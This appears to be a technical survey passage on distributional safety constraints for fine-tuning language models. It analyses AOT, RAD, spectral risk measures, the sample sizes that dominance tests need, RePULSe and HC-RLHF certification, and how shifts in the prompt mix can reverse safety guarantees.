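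V is also the smallest average penalty in an optimal transport problem, where we move one distribution onto another by pairing each of X's scores with one of Y's. Pairing x with y has a penalty of (y − x)₊, and pairing the scores in sorted order minimizes the average. Nguyen (2025) proves this in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* for penalties that are strictly convex functions of x − y, and the same argument covers (y − x)₊. If the lower of two x's is paired with the higher of two y's, swapping partners leaves the sum of the two differences unchanged but brings them closer together, so a convex penalty can't rise. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted order. For example, pairing model A's −2 with 2 and its 4 with 0 gives a total penalty of 4 for those two pairs, compared with 2 in sorted order.

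Transport between scores takes unusually little computation because scores lie on a line. Sorting them takes about n log n steps, whereas general transport problems require a table of transport costs for all n² possible pairs.

Exchanging X and Y in the formula gives V(Y, X), the average amount by which X is ahead. For model A this is 1.25. The difference between the two is always the difference in means:

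V(Y, X) − V(X, Y) = E[X] − E[Y].

Model A's lead in mean score is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. A floor has to keep V(X, Y) at zero. RAD's constraint instead requires V(Y, X) to be large.

### Alignment via Optimal Transport

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, applied rank matching to preference data. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each prompt x comes with an answer y₊ that people chose and an answer y₋ that they rejected. A model's margin on the pair is

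log(π(y₊|x) / π(y₋|x)),

which is high when the model makes the chosen answer much more probable than the rejected one. DPO pushes the margin on each pair above the reference model's margin on the same pair.

The paired form of AOT asks for dominance instead. It requires the distribution of the new model's margins to dominate the distribution of the reference's margins in the first order. At each step, training computes both models' margins on a batch of pairs, sorts the two lists and compares them by rank. If dᵢ is the amount by which the new model is ahead at rank i, the loss is the average of

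log(1 + exp(−β · dᵢ)).

An unpaired form needs only collections of good and bad answers, possibly to different prompts. The goal is for the distribution of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the good answers to dominate its distribution over the bad ones.

Melnyk and colleagues considered several penalties. Counting the ranks where the new model is behind the reference would ignore the size of the violations and give the optimiser no gradient to follow. Squaring the violations gives a gradient that shrinks as they do, so many small violations may remain. The logistic penalty above did best in their tests. It keeps rewarding the model for improving a margin that already exceeds the reference's.

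Because of this last property, the loss encourages dominance without enforcing it. With their setting of β = 0.01, the penalty is almost a straight line for gaps of 10 or so. A shortfall of 10 at one rank and a gain of 10 at another raise the combined penalty by less than half a percent compared with no gap at either rank. Shortfalls and gains of this size therefore nearly cancel, as they would in an average, and matching by rank makes much difference only when gaps reach 100 or so.

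Rank matching also ignores which pair produced which margin. If the reference has margins of 5 and −5 on two pairs and the new model has −5 and 5, the sorted lists are identical, so the new model meets the dominance condition despite reversing both preferences. DPO would penalize the first reversal. This is the pooling problem described earlier, with preference pairs instead of prompts.

In the main experiment, Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, an instruction-following model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with more than 60,000 pairs. They compared AOT with DPO and two other preference methods, KTO and IPO. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's, and a higher score is better.

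| Training method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge, four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (Merlinite-7B) | 17.1 | 28.8 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.4 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.6 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.5 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.4 |

In May 2024, this made the unpaired model one of the best of its size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The repeated runs are more informative than the ranking. In those runs, the paired form, which compares the new model with a reference, clearly beat DPO but was only about one point ahead of IPO, less than the standard deviation of either. On four other starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it beat DPO by between 0.5 and 6.5 points in single runs. The methods scored similarly on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Merlinite-7B, the paired form was within about a point of DPO on all six.

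AOT takes little compute because it trains on text from the preference data instead of generating answers. The margins change smoothly with the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Melnyk and colleagues released the code in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library.

The same shortcut makes AOT unsuitable as a safety floor. A margin measures how a model ranks two answers someone else wrote, not how good the model's own answers are. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of the chosen answer from 0.001 to 0.0001 and that of the rejected answer from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The margin rises from log 10 to log 100, although both answers have become less likely. The lost probability has moved to answers the data don't cover, which could be better or worse than either.

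None of the benchmarks in the study measures how often a model gives harmful answers. One experiment used BeaverTails, a dataset with safety annotations, but evaluated the result on the same six general benchmarks. Melnyk and colleagues say that alignment by this method isn't enough to address safety in deployment.

### How RAD trains a model

RAD scores the answers that the model generates. With C for the new model's cost and C₀ for the reference's, as before, the total improvement across quantiles is

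improvement = ∫ (Q_C₀(q) − Q_C(q))₊ dq.

Chittepu and colleagues maximise the usual reward minus a KL penalty, subject to

improvement ≥ κ,

where κ is a number that the developer chooses. One training step goes as follows.

1. The policy gives two answers to each prompt in the batch, and the cost model scores them.
2. The program gathers the costs from all processors, so that the sample is as large as possible, and reads off N quantiles q₁, …, q_N. It represents the reference's costs in the same way.
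3. For each quantile, the program works out the rate gᵢ at which the improvement would grow if qᵢ fell slightly.
4. Each answer receives the signal r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ · Σᵢ gᵢ · 1[C(x, y) ≤ qᵢ], where 1[·] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The program subtracts the signal of the other answer to the same prompt and updates the policy.
5. The multiplier λ rises if the improvement is below κ and falls if it is above.

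Step 3 is where optimal transport comes in. With plain sorting, gᵢ is 1/N if the new model's quantile is below the reference's and 0 if it is above, so it jumps when the two cross. RAD smooths the jump by letting each quantile match with several of the reference's at once. It looks for a table P, in which P_ij is the share of probability matched between the new model's quantile i and the reference's quantile j. The table should minimise

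Σ P_ij · (C₀ⱼ − Cᵢ)₊ − χ · H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P_ij · log P_ij.

H is the entropy of the table, which is larger when the matches are more spread out, and χ sets how much the spread counts. Sinkhorn iteration solves this problem. It starts with the entries exp(−cost_ij / χ), where cost_ij is (C₀ⱼ − Cᵢ)₊. It rescales the rows so that each adds to 1/N, does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until the sums settle. Every operation is a multiplication or division, so the program can differentiate through all of them.

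The smoothing probably changes little in practice. Chittepu and colleagues set χ to 0.01 and asked for an average improvement of 10, so the range of differences that smoothing affects is tiny compared with the differences that matter. Melnyk and colleagues compared ordinary and smoothed sorting on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3-70B as judge. The paired form scored 43.8 with ordinary sorting and 44.3 with smoothed sorting, and the unpaired form scored 49.2 and 48.4, respectively.

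RAD's derivation makes a second approximation, with larger consequences, by leaving out the density of costs at each quantile, which is unknown. The exact rate at which a quantile moves depends on this density. Where answers are sparse, as in the upper tail, shifting a little probability moves the quantile a long way. Without the density, if the model is ahead of the reference at every quantile, the sum in step 4 becomes the share of quantiles at or above the answer's cost, which is a measure of rank.

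Suppose the four answers in a batch have costs of −12, −8, −3 and 15, which also serve as the quantiles. The answers receive credits of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the last answer had a cost of 150 instead of 15, the differences between the credits would be the same, and only those differences affect the update. The signal therefore discourages the worst answers by the same amount however bad they are. If the density were included, the credit would fall linearly as cost rises, and the update would have the same form as Safe RLHF's penalty on the average cost.

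### Quantile weights and spectral risk measures

RAD can count some quantiles more than others. The developer chooses a weight function w(q) that integrates to one, and the improvement becomes

∫ w(q) · (Q_C₀(q) − Q_C(q))₊ dq.

In the training signal, each gᵢ gains a factor of w at that quantile.

The weights connect RAD to spectral risk measures, which summarise a cost distribution by a weighted average of its quantiles:

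ρ_w(C) = ∫ w(q) · Q_C(q) dq.

The weights must be nonnegative, integrate to one and never decrease as outcomes get worse. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 10 on the worst 10% of outcomes and zero elsewhere gives CVaR at that level. The linear weight 2q and the power weight 3q² rise gradually towards the worst outcomes. Chittepu and colleagues also tried value at risk (VaR), a single quantile. It isn't a spectral risk measure because its weight drops back to zero above that quantile.

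Any nondecreasing weight function is a mixture of CVaR weights at different levels. Second-order dominance compares CVaR at every level, so it holds exactly when no spectral risk measure is higher for the new model than for the reference. A developer who wants to keep all of these measures from rising needs only second-order dominance; first-order dominance also guarantees this but is stricter than necessary. RAD uses one weight function per run, so each run targets one of these measures.

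### What RAD's constraint allows

The constraint requires a minimum improvement but does not limit deterioration. Suppose the new model's cost is 20 lower than the reference's on 90% of quantiles and 50 higher on the worst 10%. Its improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it passes with κ = 10. It would still pass if the worst costs rose by 500, because the formula counts any deterioration as zero.

A floor needs the opposite measure:

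deterioration = ∫ (Q_C(q) − Q_C₀(q))₊ dq ≤ 0.

The deterioration in the example is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the model fails. In practice a developer would allow a small tolerance instead of zero.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large improvement doesn't by itself certify dominance. Their guarantee about spectral risk measures comes from the identity

ρ_w(C₀) − ρ_w(C) = improvement − deterioration,

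where both terms use the weights w. If the improvement is at least κ, the risk measure falls by at least κ minus the deterioration. It falls by the full κ only if, in their words, "reverse violations vanish", which means that the deterioration is zero. They write that it typically approaches zero as training converges. But their results give only the difference between the two terms, so they can't show whether it did.

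When the weights in the identity are equal, RAD's distributional constraint is weaker than the average constraint it was meant to strengthen. The improvement is then the fall in average cost plus the deterioration, so it is always at least as large as the fall in average cost. Every model that lowers the average cost by κ therefore meets RAD's constraint, and so do some models that don't. When the worst costs in the example rise by 500, the average cost rises by 32. Unweighted RAD would accept that model, although Safe RLHF with a matching threshold would reject it.

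Tail weights help, but a model can still pass while getting worse further into the tail. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the model in the original example fails because it improves nowhere in that range. But if a model's cost falls by 20 between the 90% and 99% quantiles and rises by 500 in the worst 1%, the weighted improvement is 10 × 0.09 × 20 = 18, so the model passes even though its CVaR has risen by 32.

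The training signal has a related weakness. At quantiles where the new model is behind the reference, a small reduction adds nothing to the improvement, so the rate gᵢ is zero and those quantiles contribute nothing to the update. Quantiles where the new model is already ahead continue to contribute. The signal still makes very bad answers less likely, because they rank behind the others, but it has no term that grows when the tail gets worse.

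Setting κ to zero doesn't turn the constraint into a floor either, because the improvement can never be negative and every model would pass. The direct remedy is to add a second constraint on the deterioration, with its own multiplier. Its rates would be positive only at quantiles where the new model is behind, so training would push hardest where the floor is broken. The developer could keep κ as a target for improvement.

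RAD's trained models may still have tails no worse than the reference's, because a policy that becomes safer in general usually lowers all its cost quantiles together, and the KL penalty discourages strange distributions. But the constraint doesn't guarantee that the models dominate the reference.

### Safety results on BeaverTails

Chittepu and colleagues started training from their reference model, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, and used reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. They tried seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using three random seeds and a KL coefficient of 0.1 throughout. The reference model's average cost was close to zero, so they paired κ = 10 with a Safe RLHF threshold of −10.

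RAD ran on two A100 processors and Safe RLHF on four. RAD needed fewer because of its training algorithm, not its dominance constraint. Safe RLHF trained an extra network, called a critic, to predict future reward, while RAD used a simpler algorithm without one. Because the two methods differ in their optimisers as well as their constraints, a difference in results could come from either.

For each weighting, the table gives the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe, with standard deviations across seeds. This share was 55% for the starting model and 93% for Safe RLHF. The last two columns show how often each variant won and lost against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged which of the two answers was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

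| Weighting | Weight on the worst 10% | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Wang | 14% | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 19% | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 27% | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| VaR | about 41% | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% | 24.9% |

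Five of the seven variants gave safe answers more often than Safe RLHF. The uniform and VaR variants gave them less often, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the improvement as general. The gains are modest, from 93% to at most 97%, and safety was measured with the same cost model that both methods trained against. Any unsafe answers that this model scores as safe would count as safe in both training and testing.

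The share of safe answers is also a weak measure of tail risk, because it ignores how bad the unsafe answers are. A better test compares each variant with Safe RLHF on the risk measure it was trained to reduce. The published differences are in arbitrary units, so only their signs and their size relative to the noise are informative. The CVaR variant was well ahead on its own measure, at +56.6 ± 10.4. The exponential (+22.2 ± 10.0) and Wang (+27.9 ± 15.0) variants were also ahead. For the uniform, linear and VaR variants, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation.

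The CVaR variant had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, at −12.5 ± 2.8 on the same kind of scale. It therefore gave up some average safety for a better tail, as its weights were chosen to do. This is the clearest sign in the study that the choice of weights changes the shape of the cost distribution. However, this comparison with Safe RLHF does not show whether either model dominates the reference.

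### Results on HarmBench

HarmBench is a fairer test because neither its prompts nor the judge was used in training. All the RAD variants were safer than the starting model, winning between 67% and 77% of comparisons with it. Safe RLHF won 68%, about the same as the uniform RAD variant's 67%, but the uniform variant lost 25% of its comparisons, while Safe RLHF lost only 11.5%.

In direct comparisons with Safe RLHF, the uniform variant won 38.0% and lost 39.8%, with standard deviations of 7 and 8 points. This near tie is what one would expect if unweighted RAD is no stricter than an average constraint. The power and exponential variants did better, leading by about 10 and 8 points. The linear, VaR and CVaR variants led by 4 to 8 points, which is within the variation between seeds, and the Wang variant was level with Safe RLHF.

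The uniform variant used the same optimiser as the power and exponential variants but had no advantage over Safe RLHF, so the optimiser alone probably doesn't explain their leads. Extra weight on the upper tail seems to matter more, though more weight isn't always better. The CVaR variant put all its weight on the worst tenth of the quantiles and had a smaller lead than the power variant, which put only about a quarter of its weight there. Three seeds are too few to rank the weightings with any confidence.

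The comparisons also record only which answer was less harmful, not by how much. A model that gave slightly safer answers to most prompts and disastrous answers to a few would still win most comparisons. The HarmBench results are therefore better evidence about typical answers to adversarial requests than about the rare failures that motivated RAD.

### Helpfulness by the training reward

Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness by the reward win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer gets a higher reward than another's. All the RAD variants had high win rates against the starting model. The uniform, Wang, power and exponential variants did about as well as Safe RLHF. The linear, VaR and CVaR variants had lower rewards than Safe RLHF, but the CVaR variant had the highest share of safe answers.

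The safety figures imply rough win rates against the starting model. Safe RLHF's answers were safe 96% of the time when they had a higher reward than the starting model's, 61% of the time when they had a lower reward, and 93% of the time overall, so Safe RLHF must have had the higher reward on about nine prompts in ten. The same calculation gives similar win rates for most of the RAD variants, though rounding makes them imprecise.

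These win rates come from the same reward model used in training. All the fine-tuned models had learned to score well on it and the starting model had not, so a high win rate against the starting model mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The comparison between RAD and Safe RLHF is fairer because both trained on the same reward, but one method could still have exploited the reward model's mistakes more than the other. No human judge or independent model rated helpfulness, and the study doesn't report how often any model refused harmless requests. Similar reward scores are therefore weak evidence that users would find the answers equally helpful.

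## How many samples a dominance claim needs

The floor compares two score distributions, but developers have only samples from them. Noise in a training batch produces false violations, and the solver reacts to them. In a final test after training, a real violation may not appear in the sample, and ruling one out takes far more data.

### False violations in training batches

Searching for the largest gap biases the solver towards false violations, the source of the batch-size error in light-SD's convergence theorem. At any single threshold, the sampled gap is correct on average. But the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, so for any two models

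E[largest sampled gap] ≥ largest true gap.

Two thresholds are enough to show how big this bias is when the models are identical. At the lowest possible score the gap is zero, and above all the scores it is the reference's sample mean minus the new model's. The largest gap is at least the bigger of these two numbers. If each sample has N independent scores with standard deviation σ, the difference in means is roughly normal with standard deviation σ√(2/N), and the average of its positive part is

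σ / √(πN).

For σ = 1 and batches of 512, that is 0.025. The actual bias is larger because the thresholds in between also contribute. Quadrupling the size of both samples halves the bias.

For first-order dominance, the probability that one sample dominates another by chance can be calculated exactly. Suppose the new model and the reference each have N scores, all drawn from the same continuous distribution. When the 2N scores are sorted from lowest to highest, every arrangement of the new model's scores (X) and the reference's scores (Y) is equally likely. The new sample dominates exactly when, counting up from the lowest score, the X's never outnumber the Y's. With N = 2, only two of the six arrangements qualify, YYXX and YXYX, so the probability is 1/3.

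For larger N, it is easier to count the failures. Each failing arrangement has a first point where the X's lead by one. After that point, turn every X into a Y and every Y into an X. The remaining letters had one more Y than X, so the new arrangement has N + 1 X's and N − 1 Y's in total. Every arrangement with those totals comes from exactly one failure, because its X's must lead at some point and the same swap reverses the change. The share of arrangements that fail is therefore

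C(2N, N + 1) / C(2N, N) = N / (N + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The new sample dominates with probability 1/(N + 1). With 512 scores from each model, a check for exact dominance would report a violation in 99.8% of batches even though the models are identical. A larger batch makes a false alarm more likely, although the false violations are smaller.

Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy, but still too strict. The new sample's mean and lowest score must both be at least as high as the reference sample's. When the models are identical, each condition holds half the time, and in large samples the two are almost independent, so at most about a quarter of batches can pass.

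These false violations push up an adaptive λ until the policy is somewhat safer than the floor requires, which costs some helpfulness.

### Tolerances and larger batches

A tolerance stops λ from reacting to small gaps. For a first-order floor, the swapping argument also gives the false-alarm rate, if the swap starts where the X's first lead by k. For identical models, the probability that F_X exceeds F_Y by k/N or more at some threshold is

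C(2N, N + k) / C(2N, N) ≈ exp(−k²/N).

With N = 512, a tolerance of 0.08 cuts false alarms from 99.8% of batches to about 4%, but it would also let the share of harmful answers rise from 1% to 9%. Achieving the same false-alarm rate with a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 32,000 answers from each model.

No such formula covers second-order gaps, because they depend on how the scores are spaced. Before training, a developer can estimate the noise from stored reference answers by repeatedly drawing two batches, treating one as the new model's, and recording the largest gap. A tolerance larger than 95% of these gaps would exclude most of the noise. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow one answer in 200 to score 10 points below the reference's minimum.

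More data allows a smaller tolerance, and some of it is available without generating more answers. A store with 128 reference answers per prompt would supply 8,192 reference scores for a batch of 64 prompts, which would remove most of the noise from the reference scores. Reusing recent scores from the policy helps in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, each of four processors handled 32 answers per step and kept its 256 most recent costs. The training program pooled these 1,024 costs, which covered the last eight steps, to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

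Melnyk and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores for their first-order method also rose with batch size, up to 35 samples per processor, the most that memory allowed. Their bound on the expected violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.

### Confidence bounds for a final test

After training, the developer needs an upper limit on how far the new model could fall below the floor. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one for the whole distribution function at once. Let F_N(η) be the share of N independent scores at or below η. For any t > 0,

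P(|F_N(η) − F(η)| > t for some η) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nt²).

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit the constant 2 to Pascal Massart. The inequality holds for any distribution of scores, provided the scores are independent. The simplest way to get independent scores is to draw N prompts at random and take one answer to each. Eight answers to one prompt tend to score alike, so they carry less information than one answer to each of eight prompts.

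For 95% confidence in both curves together, we allow each curve a 2.5% chance of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives t = √(ln 80 / (2N)).

| Samples from each model | Error in each curve | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 4,000 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 88,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

With 1,000 samples from each model, the true difference between the curves could be 9 percentage points worse than the sampled one. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 88,000 samples from each.

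Wei and Dudley also bound the difference between two samples directly. For two samples of equal size n from one distribution, they show that the inequality holds with the constant 2 if and only if n is at least 458. With 1,000 samples from each of two identical models, the largest gap between the sampled curves exceeds 0.061 at most 5% of the time. This bound limits false alarms, but it can't certify a floor because it assumes that the two distributions are equal, and a certificate has to cover the case where the new model is worse.

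The bound carries over to second-order dominance because the expected shortfall at η is the area under the distribution function to the left of η. If the lowest possible score is L and the curve is accurate to within t, the shortfall is accurate to within

t · (η − L).

With 1,000 samples and scores between 0 and 10, the error in each shortfall is at most 0.047 at a threshold of 1 and 0.47 at a threshold of 10. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 at every threshold would take about 8.8 million samples from each model.

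The calculation also needs a known lower limit on scores, because an answer too rare to appear in the sample could otherwise score low enough to change the shortfall by any amount. A developer can impose a limit by raising every score below L to L, but the floor then no longer depends on how far below L an answer falls.

The DKW bound requires far more samples than necessary at low thresholds, where few answers fall short. Suppose 1% of each model's answers fall short of a threshold by 2 points and the rest clear it. Measuring the difference in average shortfall to within 0.01 takes about 350,000 samples from each model with the DKW bound, but about 3,000 with an ordinary normal approximation, which takes into account how little the shortfall varies. Checking 20 thresholds, and dividing the permitted error among them, raises the 3,000 to about 7,200. Between two checked thresholds, the new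 model's average shortfall can rise by at most the distance between them times the share of its answers below the upper one. With closely spaced thresholds, any violation missed between them must therefore be small.

### Tests built for comparing language models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, designed dominance tests for ranking models. They note that exact dominance is hard to test with finite samples because it has to hold at every quantile. Their second-order test instead measures a violation ratio. Let D(p) be the integral of Q_X from 0 to p minus the same integral for Q_Y, so that X dominates Y when D(p) is never negative. The ratio is

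(integral of D² where D is negative) / (integral of D² over all p).

The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. The test assumes the ratio is above a chosen limit, and accepts dominance only if the sampled ratio is below the limit by a margin. This suits a safety floor because dominance has to be shown rather than assumed. To set the margin, the test resamples the data 1,000 times and measures how much the ratio varies.

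Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality measures into one score. Flan-T5 ranked close to last in most dominance rankings but sixth by average win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others, not how badly it loses. The tests took about 18 seconds in total.

The ratio is less suitable as a floor because it lets gains in one part of the distribution offset losses in another. Model A from the opening example has a ratio of 4/11, or 0.36, even though its worst score is −2 and the reference's is 0. It would pass at 0.4, the loosest of the three limits Nitsure and colleagues tried, and would also pass their relative test, which for two models amounts to a limit of 0.5. The ratio is also unstable when a fine-tuned model is close to its reference, because the denominator is then nearly zero and a little noise can move the ratio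 almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest gap avoids both problems and is in the same units as the score.

### Harms too rare for the sample

If harmful answers occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent answers is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, since ln 0.05 is about −3. Finding no harmful answers in a test of 3,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that p is below 1 in a million takes about three million answers, none of them harmful.

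Training batches are much smaller. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, about 60% of batches of 512 contain no harmful answers. In those batches, the solver cannot detect a violation at the lowest thresholds, while noise creates false violations at higher thresholds. The sampled gap can therefore be too large overall and still leave out the failures that matter most.

Comparing two rare rates takes more samples than bounding one. A developer needs about 18,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

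*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem for learning. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the policy produces it, so as bad answers become rarer, training has fewer opportunities to reduce them further. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, the proposal q, to find bad answers.

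1. The policy answers a batch of prompts and receives an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.
2. The proposal writes several answers to the same prompts.
3. Each of these gets a weight proportional to π(y|x) · exp(−γ · r(x, y)) / q(y|x), where γ is a positive constant. The weights favour answers that score badly but that the policy is still fairly likely to give.
4. A second update lowers the policy's probability of the heavily weighted answers, and the proposal learns to produce more answers of that kind.

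RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

In the simplest test of RePULSe, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the total probability of offensive words could be calculated exactly. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly and then almost stopped. RePULSe kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. On two larger models, with 135 million and about one billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very low-scoring answers. The result may not hold for large models. The KL penalties were high, so all the methods had nearly converged. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many passes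 through the data. The proposal also has few bad answers to learn from when the model is already safe.

A proposal could make testing cheaper too. The policy's expected shortfall equals

the average over the proposal's answers of (π(y|x) / q(y|x)) · (η − s(x, y))₊,

provided that the proposal can produce every answer that falls short. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the policy's answers is harmful and the proposal makes each of them 500 times as likely. Half of the proposal's answers are then harmful, and each counts for 1/500. From 1,000 answers, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 3%, which would take a million answers from the policy itself. In practice the ratio π/q varies enormously between long texts, and a kind of harm that the proposal never finds would be missing from the estimate. Zhao and colleagues used the weights only for training. A proposal therefore seems better suited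 to finding violations than to certifying that there are none. It is also a model trained to give harmful answers, so a developer would have to keep it secure.

### Certifying an average with HC-RLHF

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, is a useful model for a certified floor. It follows the Seldonian framework from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017). A Seldonian algorithm must return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user defines what is acceptable and chooses δ.

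One of their examples already sets a floor on an average. The algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and had to avoid making dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial treatment. In 200 trials it never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, whereas a standard algorithm often did.

HC-RLHF applies this to the average cost of a language model's answers in three stages.

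1. It sets aside some prompts for a safety test and trains on the rest.
2. It trains a candidate under a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay below the threshold. Without this margin, training would tend to stop right at the threshold and the candidate would often fail the test.
3. The candidate answers the m held-out prompts, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

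average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. If the bound is at or below the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

The experiments used δ = 0.1 and usually 4,000 held-out prompts. With these values, the bound adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the sample mean. The bound assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require this assumption, but it adds 0.017 times the range of possible costs. For costs with a standard deviation of 5 and a range of 40, the normal bound would add 0.10 and Hoeffding's would add 0.68.

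In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. By the rule for rare harms, zero failures in 30 independent trials would imply a failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, which only just supports δ = 0.1. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials couldn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

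Another experiment tested HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model at five cost thresholds from 0 to −12, with only one run per method at each threshold. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The strict constraint didn't seem to make answers less helpful. On 100 test prompts, a GPT-4-family judge preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

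The certificate covers only the average learned cost. HC-RLHF trained its cost model on rankings alone, without the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that Safe RLHF used, so nothing in the data ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Replacing the average with a dominance test

A dominance version would keep the three stages but have both models answer the held-out prompts. The test would compute an upper bound on the gap at every threshold and return the new model only if all the bounds were below a tolerance ε.

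The tolerance must be above zero. The true gap is never negative at the reference's lowest score, so any bound that allows for sampling error is above zero there, and even a perfectly safe candidate would fail with a tolerance of zero.

The DKW bound requires no assumptions about the distributions, but it needs many samples. At δ = 0.1 with 4,000 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, it adds at most 0.043 to the sampled gap. If the sampled gap is zero, certifying a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 74,000 held-out prompts. The five-threshold experiment used 72,000 prompts for training, so its test set would have to be about as large as its training set.

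Paired answers make the test more affordable. For each held-out prompt i, let

dᵢ(η) = (η − new score)₊ − (η − reference score)₊.

The average of dᵢ(η) estimates the gap, and differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel. The developer can apply HC-RLHF's t bound at each of 20 thresholds with an error probability of δ/20. Dividing δ this way roughly doubles the margin needed for one threshold. If dᵢ(η) has a standard deviation of 0.2, 4,000 prompts give a margin of 0.008, about a fifth of the DKW margin at the top of the scale.

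The t bound is unreliable for rare harms. If no answer from either model falls below a threshold, every difference is zero, so the standard deviation and the margin are zero too. But 4,000 answers without a failure are still consistent with a harm rate of about 1 in 750, at the confidence level needed for each of 20 thresholds. If a harmful answer could fall 10 points below the threshold, the expected shortfall could be as high as 0.013. At the lowest thresholds, the developer should therefore multiply an upper bound on the failure rate by the largest possible shortfall.

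Retesting also weakens the guarantee. If a candidate fails, the developer may train another and test it on the same prompts. If ten unsafe candidates each had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. The developer needs fresh prompts and a smaller δ for each attempt, so that the error probabilities add up to no more than the original δ.

An advantage of a dominance floor is that if a candidate fails, the developer can keep the reference model, which always meets its own floor. HC-RLHF uses a fixed threshold, which its base model may miss.

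### When prompts or behaviour differ in use

All these guarantees assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. HC-RLHF states this assumption explicitly and warns that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

A change in the mix of prompts can reverse a dominance result even if both models behave exactly as they did in the test. Suppose 95% of test prompts are ordinary, and the new model fails on 1% of them and the reference on 2%. The other 5% are attacks, on which the new model fails 30% of the time and the reference 15%. Overall, the new model fails on 2.45% of prompts and the reference on 2.65%, so the new model passes. If attacks rise to 10% of prompts, the new model fails on 3.9% and the reference on 3.3%.

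Separate floors for ordinary prompts and attacks would have caught this. A new model that meets the floor on each category also meets it on any mixture of them. But separate floors don't protect against new kinds of attack or changes within a category.

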